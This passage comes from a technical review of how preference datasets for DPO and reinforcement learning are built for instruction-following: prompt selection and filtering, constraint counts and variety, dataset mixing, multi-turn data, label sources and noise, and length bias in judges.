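He et al. instead selected prompts by the variance of the judge's scores, again on the scale from 0 to 9, across five responses sampled from different models. The low-variance group had a variance of at most 1.5, and the high-variance group had a variance above 3. After DPO, the low-variance group did best on every benchmark, beating prompts with higher variance by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard. It also scored an average of 2.2 points higher than a set of prompts that two language models had both given the top mark for quality.

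They argue that prompts with low variance make a model learn subtle distinctions, whereas high variance often comes from obvious errors or a vague prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that the variance limits the margin. If two of five scores differ by *d*, the variance of all five is at least *d*²/10. For a difference of four, that is 1.6, which exceeds the limit for the low group. If the pairs came from the same five responses, the low group could not contain any pair with a margin of four or more, the range that did so badly in the study's margin experiment.

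The margin cannot account for everything, because the variance filter raised the average from 44.61 to 45.68 in the step-by-step test even though the margins were already restricted to two or three points.

A prompt's group could also depend on which models answered it. Phi-3-mini scored about three points below most other models in the pool. Four equal scores and one that is three points lower have a variance of 1.44, just under the limit, so prompts that Phi-3-mini answered would often have ended up in a higher group. The filter may therefore have removed Phi-3-mini's responses as much as unsuitable prompts.

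### Filtering out bad prompts

A prompt can also seem hard because it is unclear or incomplete. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that such prompts lead to poor responses, because the model has to guess what the user wants, and to varied ones, because it guesses differently each time. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), detects these prompts from the responses.

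In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The reward model ArmoRM selected the best response as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one. RIP then kept a prompt only if it met three conditions:

- the reward of its rejected response was above the median for rejected responses;
- the length of its rejected response was above the median;
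- the reward gap between its two responses was below the median gap.

Only 4,538 prompts passed. The table compares DPO on these prompts with several alternatives. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All prompts | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| All prompts, rejected response from the bottom quarter | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
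| Most complex prompts | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| Prompts rated useful by a language model | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Complexity here means the number of topics and intentions a tagging model finds in a prompt. Selecting complex prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score, while RIP raised it by 9.4 points with less than a quarter of the data.

RIP changes the pairs as well as the prompts, because the rejected responses that remain are better, longer and closer to the chosen ones. The third row of results helps separate these effects by keeping all the prompts but using a less extreme rejected response in place of the worst of 64. This did not improve AlpacaEval 2 scores, but it produced about half of RIP's gain on ArenaHard and three quarters of its gain on WildBench. Much of the benefit on those two benchmarks may come from avoiding extreme rejected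 responses, which also did harm in *Finding the Sweet Spot*.

RIP also improved the set of prompts, reducing the share that GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct both rated as poor from 22.9 to 8.9 percent. Many of the prompts it removed were fragments of stories, films or code with no clear request. RIP is therefore weak evidence against hard prompts, since a clear request with six constraints is difficult for a different reason. The filter could still discard some clear but difficult requests, because it removes prompts with a large reward gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge are not necessarily bad and often concern technical subjects.

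RIP also worked in settings unlike the main experiment. On HelpSteer2, where people had scored the responses, keeping half of the prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.2 to 34.6. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models usual in this research, the score rose from 54.3 to 67.7. When the 8B model's responses were used to choose the prompts, the score still reached 64.5, so a large model can get much of the benefit from filtering done with a small one.

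The filter also helps with synthetic prompts. Prompts that Llama generated from unfiltered WildChat examples led to a score of 49.1. Applying RIP to them raised the score to 58.3, and generating the prompts from RIP-selected examples raised it further, to 60.2.

### Hard prompts and hard pairs

A pair can be difficult even if its prompt is easy, for instance when the two responses are almost equally good or the label is wrong. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) identifies difficult examples by their high validation loss. In experiments with four SFT models on UltraFeedback, training on overly difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4 percent. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* changes the DPO loss to leave out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs, on the grounds that they can dominate the gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences.

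Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping the 10 to 15 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, which they regard as the most difficult. A pair with a small implicit gap also has a high DPO loss under the scoring model, so the researchers are choosing opposite ends of nearly the same scale.

Qi's study used different models for scoring and training, so a pair that was difficult for the scoring model may have been easy for the model in training. This could be part of the explanation. The selected pairs also did only slightly better than random ones, so the case for difficult pairs is not strong. None of these experiments varied the number of constraints in a prompt.

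### More constraints under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model generates responses during training and a program rewards them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* trained models this way on prompts with one to *n* constraints, and varied *n* from one to six. For a Tülu 3 model that had already gone through DPO, a maximum of five or six constraints led to better results than a maximum of three or fewer. This is surprising because the test prompts have fewer constraints, at most three in IFEval and two in IFBench.

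The results for Qwen2.5 are less uniform.

| Maximum constraints per training prompt | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 48.9 |
| 2 | 79.9 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 55.8 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 54.1 |

Training on prompts with several constraints produced higher scores on both IFEval and IFBench than training on prompts with one, but the IFBench score was highest when prompts had at most three. The training data included IFEval's constraints but not IFBench's, so very long lists may have helped mainly with constraints the model had seen in training. Prompts with more constraints also give the model more practice, since it receives a reward for each constraint its response meets.

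The conflict with Kim's result is smaller than it looks. If prompts are spread evenly from one to six constraints, they average 3.5, fewer than the easiest training prompts in Kim's experiment had. Performance could rise up to about four constraints and fall beyond that, in which case each result would hold for the range tested.

GRPO, the algorithm used here, may also work better on hard prompts. It samples 16 responses to each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. On a prompt with six constraints, a response that meets four can earn an above-average reward if the others meet only two or three. A DPO dataset that requires nearly perfect chosen responses would leave this prompt out.

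DPO could learn from the same comparison if developers accepted a chosen response that meets four of six constraints. But its pairs are fixed and reflect what the model could do before training, whereas under GRPO a prompt that is too hard at the start can become useful once the model improves. The researchers trained DPO and GRPO on the same prompts but did not vary the number of constraints in that comparison, so it can't show which algorithm makes better use of hard prompts.

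Another difference is that every training set with a maximum of six constraints also contains prompts with one or two, while each of Kim's datasets had a single difficulty level. Easy prompts might teach individual constraints that the model then learns to combine. With DPO on open-ended requests, though, the weaker models did slightly better without the hardest quarter of prompts, even though the training data also included easier ones.

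The need for ready-made pairs has the most support of these explanations. Successful responses cluster on easy prompts, and training on Kim's six-constraint prompts gave good results on the harder tests when the pairs covered a range of margins. The missing experiment would train the same model with both algorithms on prompts with exactly four constraints, prompts with exactly six, and a mixture of one to six.

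## How varied should the prompts be?

Datasets whose prompts are equally difficult can still differ in four ways: how many distinct prompts they contain, how many tasks they cover, how many types of constraint they use, and whether they consist of single requests or longer conversations. Tasks and constraints can vary independently. For example, a thousand requests for library notices could each have different constraints, while a thousand unrelated questions could all forbid commas.

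The evidence on prompt numbers and tasks comes from DPO, while the main experiments on constraint types used reinforcement learning.

### New prompts or more pairs per prompt?

A developer who wants a larger dataset can collect new prompts or make more pairs from the existing ones. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared the two options, using a form of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. Several benchmarks improved when the added pairs had new prompts, but not when they reused the same prompts. To test reuse, the researchers paired up the four responses that UltraFeedback contains for each of its roughly 64,000 prompts, making datasets of 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest dataset did about as well on average as the one with 64,000 pairs, though scores on AlpacaEval and on tests of reading and arithmetic fell slightly as the repetition increased.

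Together, the two results suggest that the benefit of new prompts doesn't come only from longer training. Adding either new or repeated prompts enlarges the dataset and so increases the number of training steps, but the repeated prompts brought no overall gain.

But repetition was probably not the only change. Four responses can form six pairs, and 383,000 is almost exactly six pairs per prompt, so the larger dataset probably included every pair. The best response can be the chosen one in only three of those six pairs, the second best in two and the third best in one. If the chosen response in the smaller dataset was always the best one, as in the popular version of UltraFeedback, then the chosen responses in the larger dataset were worse on average. That alone could lower AlpacaEval scores.

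DPO usually follows SFT, so developers also have to decide whether to reuse the SFT prompts, though the choice seems to matter little. The Tülu researchers compared 100,000 reused prompts with prompts from the same sources that were not used in SFT. The unused prompts did slightly better, and combining both did best. But with WildChat prompts, adding only reused ones gave a better average score than adding both kinds. The final dataset for the 8B model therefore leaves out 82,783 unused WildChat prompts that the 70B model's dataset includes.

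*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of open models whose developers relied more on reused prompts. The DPO dataset for the reasoning models has 200,000 prompts, and only about 34,000 of them were absent from the SFT data. The developers also tuned the dataset's size along with the learning rate, because they found that preference training works well only if it stops early. These choices are compatible with the Tülu result if new prompts help only up to a point. They also fit the RIP experiments, in which training on fewer than a quarter of the prompts worked better than training on the full set.

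Variety in the responses may matter as well. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a mixed preference dataset raised the IFEval score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by 9.2 points, while five datasets that each used a single pair of models to generate responses raised it by 2.3 on average.

### Which tasks do public datasets cover?

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five public preference datasets with the same settings. TuluDPO is the dataset for Tülu 3 8B. ORPO, which shares its name with a training method, collects high-scoring pairs from several sources. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 appeared in earlier experiments. Code-Preference-Pairs contrasts working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs.

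To compare the datasets' contents, the researchers used Magpie, a framework for labeling data with language models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigned each prompt to one of 12 task categories and rated its difficulty and quality. A separate reward model scored both responses to each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts in the three largest technical and factual categories, followed by IFEval scores after DPO. Both models had gone through SFT on the Tülu data before DPO.

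| Dataset | Size | Information seeking | Mathematics | Coding | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 38% | 17% | 12% | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 49% | 4% | 13% | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 38% | 29% | 9% | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 51% | 3% | 5% | 73.9 | 70.2 |
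| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 69.9 | 71.1 |

TuluDPO was the best dataset for both models. Three of the other four left Llama slightly worse at IFEval, although all of them helped Qwen.

The mix of tasks does not explain TuluDPO's lead. TuluDPO and ORPO have the same share of information-seeking prompts, yet Llama scores almost nine points higher on IFEval when trained on TuluDPO. TuluDPO is about six times as large, which may account for some of the gap. A more direct explanation is that about 35 percent of its pairs (96,212) come from sources chosen or built for instruction-following. Of these, 65,530 have prompts with constraints from IFEval's list.

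Magpie's categories describe the subject of a request, so they don't show whether it includes constraints. A factual question counts as information seeking with or without a word limit. Two datasets with a similar mix of tasks can therefore give a model very different amounts of practice with constraints.

Adding data for a task also doesn't guarantee better performance on it. The Tülu researchers tested synthetic preference data for instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Only the instruction-following data raised scores on the benchmark it targeted. The mathematics and coding sets slightly lowered the overall average.

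### Mixing the datasets

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix, in four steps.

1. **Filter the pairs.** Keep a pair only if its prompt is of good or excellent quality and harder than "very easy", and if the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
2. **Set a minimum reward.** Drop the pairs whose chosen responses fall in the bottom quarter of their dataset by reward. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code does not dominate the mixture.
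3. **Remove duplicate prompts.** Keep the version with the highest-scoring chosen response. This leaves about 170,000 pairs.
4. **Restore neglected tasks.** Add 17,000 pairs on mathematics and coding, then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The last group needs high rewards, but its prompts can be of only average quality.

The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO. The table shows IFEval scores for the successive versions.

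| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 81.1 | 79.9 |

The researchers repeated the comparison with six other models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The first version scored below TuluDPO on IFEval for seven of the eight models. The final version scored above it for all eight, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. These gains are small, but they are consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

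Djuhera and colleagues credit the last improvement to the 3,000 added pairs. They report that these pairs raised the share of information-seeking prompts from 33.4 to 38.7 percent, but 3,000 pairs could raise it by only about one percentage point. Their appendix gives a more plausible rise, from 31.8 to 32.7 percent.

The sources of the pairs changed much more. By the paper's percentages, the last step added about 12,000 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback. Since TuluDPO gives better IFEval scores than UltraFeedback, this change could explain part of the gain.

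UltraMix also draws 81 percent of its data from TuluDPO, so two other experiments in the paper better show the effect of pooling datasets. In both, the researchers removed only the pairs that the reward model ranked in the opposite order. Training on the filtered TuluDPO gave IFEval scores of 80.7 for Llama and 78.3 for Qwen, while training on the filtered mixture gave 77.6 and 76.6. A wider range of sources therefore made the models worse at following exact instructions, probably because constraint prompts made up a smaller share of the data. UltraMix needed its other filters to overcome this.

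### More types of constraint

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* varied the constraints themselves, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The starting model was Tülu 3 8B after DPO.

One study trained models on 29 new types of constraint, several of which require copying or editing part of the prompt, plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's types. Models trained on both full sets scored highest on IFEval, while the number of IFEval types had less effect on IFBench scores. The IFEval result is weak evidence that variety itself helps, since each added type is also one that IFEval tests.

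Another experiment kept the types of constraint but changed their parameters. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, the test might use values from 1 to 20 and the training prompts values from 20 to 40. Models trained on a separate range consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did as well as training on exactly those values, and often better. Apparently, a model trained only on generous limits does not learn to follow strict ones equally well. A wide range avoids this problem and is easy to implement, because a developer only has to change the numbers in the prompts.

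The researchers also removed one category of constraint at a time from the training data. Removing length or keyword constraints hurt the IFEval score most. Removing constraints on letter case or format hardly mattered, and the model still scored about 89.7. The table compares these results with the starting model's accuracy in each category and the accuracy of the final model, which trained on every category.

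| Category | Before training | After training on all categories | Effect of removing the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | among the largest losses |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | among the largest losses |
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 | hardly any |
| Format | 94.2 | 99.2 | hardly any |

Removing a category hurt performance most when the model had the most to learn in it. Format constraints may be unnecessary only because this model could already follow most of them, and a weaker model might need them. Training on the other categories may also have helped with the removed one, but measuring that would require separate scores for the removed category. The results also depend on how many test constraints each category has, since a loss in a common category lowers the overall score more.

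### Do these results apply to preference pairs?

These experiments show which constraints a model can learn from when it receives fresh feedback on its own attempts, but not how many types of constraint a DPO dataset needs. Kim and colleagues used 23 types in their DPO experiments and did not vary that number.

DPO trains a constraint directly only when the two responses in a pair differ on it, so constraints that a model nearly always meets yield few useful pairs. Suppose a model meets a format constraint 94 percent of the time, as the Tülu model in the table does, and each response is an independent attempt. Randomly paired responses then differ on that constraint only 11 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a length constraint that the model meets 69 percent of the time.

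Reinforcement learning makes better use of rare failures. Under the same assumption, at least one of GRPO's 16 responses would break the format constraint on 62 percent of prompts. A list of many constraint types may therefore provide more variety for GRPO than for DPO. Developers who build preference pairs could count how often the two responses differ on each type rather than how often it appears in the prompts.

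Two datasets in *Tulu 3* illustrate why this contrast matters. For the first, GPT-4o rewrote prompts to relax one constraint, so that a response to the new prompt would no longer satisfy the original and could serve as the rejected response. In the library example, the rewritten prompt might allow any number of exclamation marks, and a notice with only one would be the rejected response to the original prompt. The roughly 20,000 resulting pairs significantly improved IFEval scores.

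For the second dataset, the researchers added IFEval constraints to existing prompts and kept about 26,000 of more than 66,000 pairs after checking that the chosen response met the constraints. They did not require the rejected response to break one. These pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point. A likely reason for the smaller gain is that the two responses in a pair did not reliably differ in whether they met the constraints, but this isn't a controlled comparison because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in who wrote the responses.

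A direct test could use the 23 constraint types from Kim and colleagues. Researchers would train one model on five types and another on all 23, with the same number of pairs and the same margin, then test both on constraints outside the 23. They would also match the datasets on how often paired responses differ on a constraint. Otherwise, the dataset with more types could produce the better model only because it happened to include more types the model had yet to learn.

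### Single requests and conversations

A prompt can also include earlier turns of a conversation. A user might ask for the library notice, see a draft, and then ask for capital letters. The model has to follow the new instruction while still meeting the original request.

He and colleagues split their prompts into single-turn and multi-turn groups and built preference pairs from each in the same way. The multi-turn prompts improved results only on the second turn of MT-Bench, by 0.7 points. Most of the benchmarks are single-turn, so the study could easily have missed other benefits for longer conversations.

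*TurnWise* (2026) adds multi-turn pairs to the complete preference dataset of Olmo 3 7B. Like Geng and colleagues, it pairs a stronger model with a weaker one. One version uses GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another uses Qwen 3 models with 32 and 0.6 billion parameters. This design suits developers better than choosing between the two formats, because they seldom have a reason to give up single-turn data.

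*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* compared both formats and a mixture of the two in its reinforcement learning experiments. A multi-turn prompt contains a request, a response and a second request to rewrite that response to meet a constraint. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval's constraints.

| Training data | Single-turn test | Multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|
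| Single-turn | 89.1 | 85.2 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 90.2 |
| Both | 86.6 | 89.5 |

Each format worked best for its own test. Training only on rewriting lowered scores on single requests by 7.6 points compared with single-turn training, while the mixture lowered them by 2.5 and kept nearly all the improvement in rewriting. On the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench, the mixture did best in both formats. It also did better than single-turn data for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, raising the IFEval score from 79.9 to 85.2 on single requests and from 57.4 to 62.5 on rewriting.

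Rewriting a draft to meet one new constraint is only a small part of conversation. The tests do not measure whether a model still follows a constraint several turns after the user set it, or whether it notices that a later instruction replaces an earlier one. Preference pairs could cover both cases if the rejected response followed the latest message but ignored an earlier instruction that still applied.

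## Who should judge the responses, and what biases do the labels carry?

If a rejected response follows the latest message but ignores an earlier instruction, the labeler has to notice the omission. Four kinds of labeler are common.

| Source of labels | What it can assess | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | any requirement, including tone and usefulness | paid time for every comparison | disagreement, slips under a heavy workload, a liking for length |
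| Reward model | overall quality, as its training data define it | one pass through a network per response | a liking for length, poor detection of broken constraints |
| LLM judge | anything a prompt can describe | reading and scoring every response | a liking for length, overlooked violations |
| Program | requirements that code can test | almost nothing | bugs, no view of anything else |

People can label fairly consistently when the question is narrow. For *IF-RewardBench*, 22 trained students judged whether a response met a single constraint. Their initial agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

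### Asking a language model for a score

He et al. compared a reward model with an LLM judge. The reward model, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, scored 94.3 on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two labeled responses. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored 84.0. Yet DPO on the judge's labels gave better results than DPO on the reward model's labels on every benchmark, by an average of 1.4 points. A reward model's RewardBench score is therefore a poor guide to how useful its labels will be.

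LLM judges are not better in general. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared another version of the Skywork model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a plain judge. On InFoBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests with several requirements each, the model trained on Skywork's labels scored 82.0, and the one trained on the judge's labels scored 76.1. The judge's labels also lowered strict IFEval accuracy to 68.9, almost as far as Skywork's had.

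He and colleagues also tested six ways of prompting the judge, using the same prompts and number of pairs each time. When the judge saw two responses together, they averaged its scores over both orders, because judges can favor a response for its position.

| What the judge received | ArenaHard | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 33.8 | 26.4 | 43.45 |
| Two responses | 31.9 | 24.8 | 41.47 |
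| Two, with a request to explain | 32.7 | 23.8 | 41.75 |
| Two, with general guidelines | 31.8 | 23.5 | 41.30 |
| Two, with general guidelines and a request to explain | 31.9 | 22.9 | 41.23 |
| Two, with detailed guidelines for the task and a request to explain | 29.6 | 23.8 | 40.33 |
| No training | 13.8 | 24.3 | 34.03 |

Scoring one response at a time worked best. It also needs only four calls to the judge for four responses, while comparing all six pairs in both orders needs twelve. The researchers suggest that two responses overload the judge's context and that detailed guidelines narrow its focus too much. But they tried guidelines only with two responses in view, so it is unclear whether a list of criteria would harm single scoring. All six methods improved the average by at least six points, twice the difference between the best and worst methods.

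In the last test, a single score at temperature zero, where the judge always gives its most probable answer, beat the average of five randomly sampled scores by 1.9 points and a probability-weighted score by 1.4. He and colleagues attribute the first result to sampling noise, but that can't explain the second, because the weighted score involves no sampling. It averages the digits 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities, and the average of very many sampled scores would approach the same value.

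Fractional scores may be part of the problem. Whole-number scores often tie, and a developer can skip those pairs, but fractional scores seldom tie, so a difference of 0.1 can decide a label. This would also explain why averaging did no obvious harm in the checklist study, which took the mean of 25 scores for each requirement but kept only the 40 percent of pairs with the largest differences. Averaging fewer scores made that study's labels slightly less accurate.

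### Letting model size decide

Labels can also cost nothing. In their weak preference data, Geng and colleagues treated the larger model's response as the better one. By comparison, GPT-4o's annotation of the original Tülu 3 data cost about 10,000 dollars, or roughly four cents per prompt. To test this size rule, they had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, which pairs responses from Qwen's 3B and 1.5B models. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5 percent of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a lower average over 11 benchmarks than training on the size rule's labels (62.9 against 63.4), but a slightly higher score on IFEval (79.5 against 78.6).

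GPT-4o is not always right, and many disagreements probably concern responses of similar quality, where either label does little harm. We therefore can't conclude that DPO is unaffected by an error rate of 19.5 percent.

Besides mislabeling some pairs, the size rule has the weakness of He's one-sided pairs, where style can give away the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes this with a formula. Suppose a fraction $p_c$ of the larger model's responses have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction $p_r$ of the smaller model's do. Someone who looked only at this feature could guess the label with accuracy

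$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

Suppose a dataset always labels the larger model's response as preferred. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 percent, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, matches the label 75 percent of the time. More data from the same two models would not reduce this accuracy. Relabeling would help only in part, because if a judge reversed 19.5 percent of these labels, regardless of bullet points, the accuracy would still be about 65 percent.

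The experiments suggest that such shortcuts matter. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 7.8 points on IFEval from a dataset with many source models and an LLM judge, but lost 0.3 points on average when the responses came from a single pair of models and the labels were based on model size. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting features perfectly separated the chosen and rejected responses from one model pair.

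The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Geng's relabeling test kept the responses fixed, while the OLMo experiment changed both the responses and the labels. Response lengths also differed. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82 percent of pairs, whereas the chosen responses in Geng's best dataset were on average shorter than the rejected ones. Length is not the whole explanation, since pairs of OLMo models with almost no length difference also gave poor results.

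Qwen1.5-4B-Chat lost 0.05 points on IFEval when the responses came from two models and gained 9.1 points when they came from nine, with no judge in either case. The researchers attribute the gain to the variety of models, but they also replaced the size rule with a ranking based partly on the models' IFEval scores, so the new labels probably contained more information about following constraints.

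### How much label noise can DPO tolerate?

Suppose every pair has an obviously better response, but a fraction ε of the labels are reversed at random. At the first step of DPO all pairs have equal weight, so each reversed pair cancels a correct one. With ε at 20 percent, 60 percent of the original push remains, and with ε at 40 percent only 20 percent does. Later, the reversed pairs gain weight because the model's ranking contradicts their labels. If the model can't tell which pairs are reversed, the loss is lowest when

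$$\beta\,\big(h(y_{\text{better}})-h(y_{\text{worse}})\big)=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is 1.39 for 20 percent noise and 0.41 for 40 percent. The model still learns to prefer the right response, but the noise limits how far it separates the two.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) deliberately reversed labels and measured how often the DPO model beat its SFT starting point. Across four comparisons, reversing 20 percent of the labels lowered the win rate by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and reversing 40 percent lowered it by 15.6 to 19.4. Even then, DPO won more than half the time. The win rate of Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels, fell by at most 2.8 points at 20 percent and 12.4 at 40 percent. Random reversals affect clear pairs as often as close ones, which may be why they did more damage than the size rule's disagreements with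 GPT-4o.

Developers can also try to find the bad labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on cleaned and original data. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained models' responses.

| Treatment of suspect pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
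| Keep them | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o finds them; remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o finds them; reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models; remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models; reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect preference pairs worked better than reversing their labels in every comparison here, and identifying those pairs with a committee of reward models gave better results than using GPT-4o alone. The scores may overstate the committee's advantage, because a reward model also did the final scoring.

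Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. No label can make such a pair useful, so part of the gain comes from better prompts, as in the RIP experiments.

Reversal did help on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues with human labels. *RLTHF* (2025) found the same when it reversed the 25 percent of labels in this dataset that conflicted with its own model's predictions. Reversing labels makes sense when annotators picked the wrong response, but not when both responses are bad.

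### How a preference for length breaks a word limit

Random errors partly cancel, but a bias pushes every affected pair in the same direction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people and reward models prefer longer responses even at equal quality, and that DPO then encourages verbosity because the chosen responses are systematically longer. DPO's loss adds to the effect because its log-ratios are sums over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 200-token response gains 4 and a 100-token response gains 2.

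Suppose the library prompt sets a limit of 50 words, and the model can write one of two notices.

| | Short notice | Long notice |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 45 words | 60 words |
| Extra content | none | a sentence about parking |
| Meets the limit | yes | no |
| Written by the model before training | 80% | 20% |
| Preferred by the judge when they meet | 30% | 70% |

The judge prefers the long notice in 70 percent of pairs because it likes the additional detail and often overlooks the word limit. Each pair contains one long notice that breaks the limit and one short notice that meets it. DPO's loss on these pairs is lowest when the model's implied preference for the long notice is also 70 percent. With β at 1, this multiplies the model's odds of writing a long notice by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.58, so the model breaks the limit 37 percent of the time instead of 20. A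 smaller β would allow a larger shift. A program that counted words would have chosen the short notice in every pair.

This can happen even if no training prompt contains a word limit. A model that learns to add a sentence to ordinary answers may also add one when the prompt sets a limit.

In Geng's relabeling test, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those of the model trained on size labels. The researchers think the extra length explains the first model's lower score on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Training on human labels also lengthens answers. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO training on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, made models' answers 96 tokens longer at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion.

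### Remedies for length bias

Some remedies change the loss. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length, as the Tülu 3 developers did, removes the advantage of having more tokens, but the labels still favor long responses. R-DPO adds a penalty for length, which removed 77 to 89 percent of the added length in the *BA-DPO* experiments, but the model then favored the shorter response too often. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), R-DPO shortened answers by only 6 percent. The right strength of the penalty evidently depends on the data.

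SamPO tries to reduce length bias by sampling tokens so that both responses contribute equally to the loss. In the MultiPref experiments, it produced longer answers than plain DPO, yet the LLM judge gave it the highest score at 8 billion parameters. The judge ranked all the methods by answer length, with the longest first. A developer who tests a length remedy with such a judge could reject it because it shortens answers.

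Other remedies change the data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimates how a reward model's score depends on response length and corrects for this dependence before choosing pairs, which narrows the length gap between chosen and rejected responses.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, use a simpler filter for their Japanese and English models. For each prompt, the SFT model writes four responses and gpt-oss-120b scores them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided the top score exceeds 6 and the gap is at least 2 points. The developers then drop the pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

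This filter limits the size of the length difference but not its direction. If every chosen response were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one, all the pairs would pass and the model would still learn to write longer responses. The filter can also discard useful pairs. For a prompt with a 50-word limit, a correct 45-word notice and a failed 90-word one differ in length by a factor of two, and that difference is what the model should learn.

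*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning, which avoids that problem by adding length limits to existing training prompts. Whether length counts for or against a response then depends on the instruction.

### When does a judge miss a broken constraint?

*IF-RewardBench* tests judges on 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. All responses to an instruction come from one model, which keeps differences in style small. The table gives two F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The last column measures how closely the judge's ranking of whole responses matches the reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

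| Judge | F1, constraint met | F1, constraint broken | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The responses met 74.6 percent of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.85 in the first column. The Llama and Qwen judges do no better. This is worrying because preference datasets often rely on such models, including Qwen-2.5-72B in two of the studies above. Dedicated reward models were even worse at ranking responses, with no score above 0.2.

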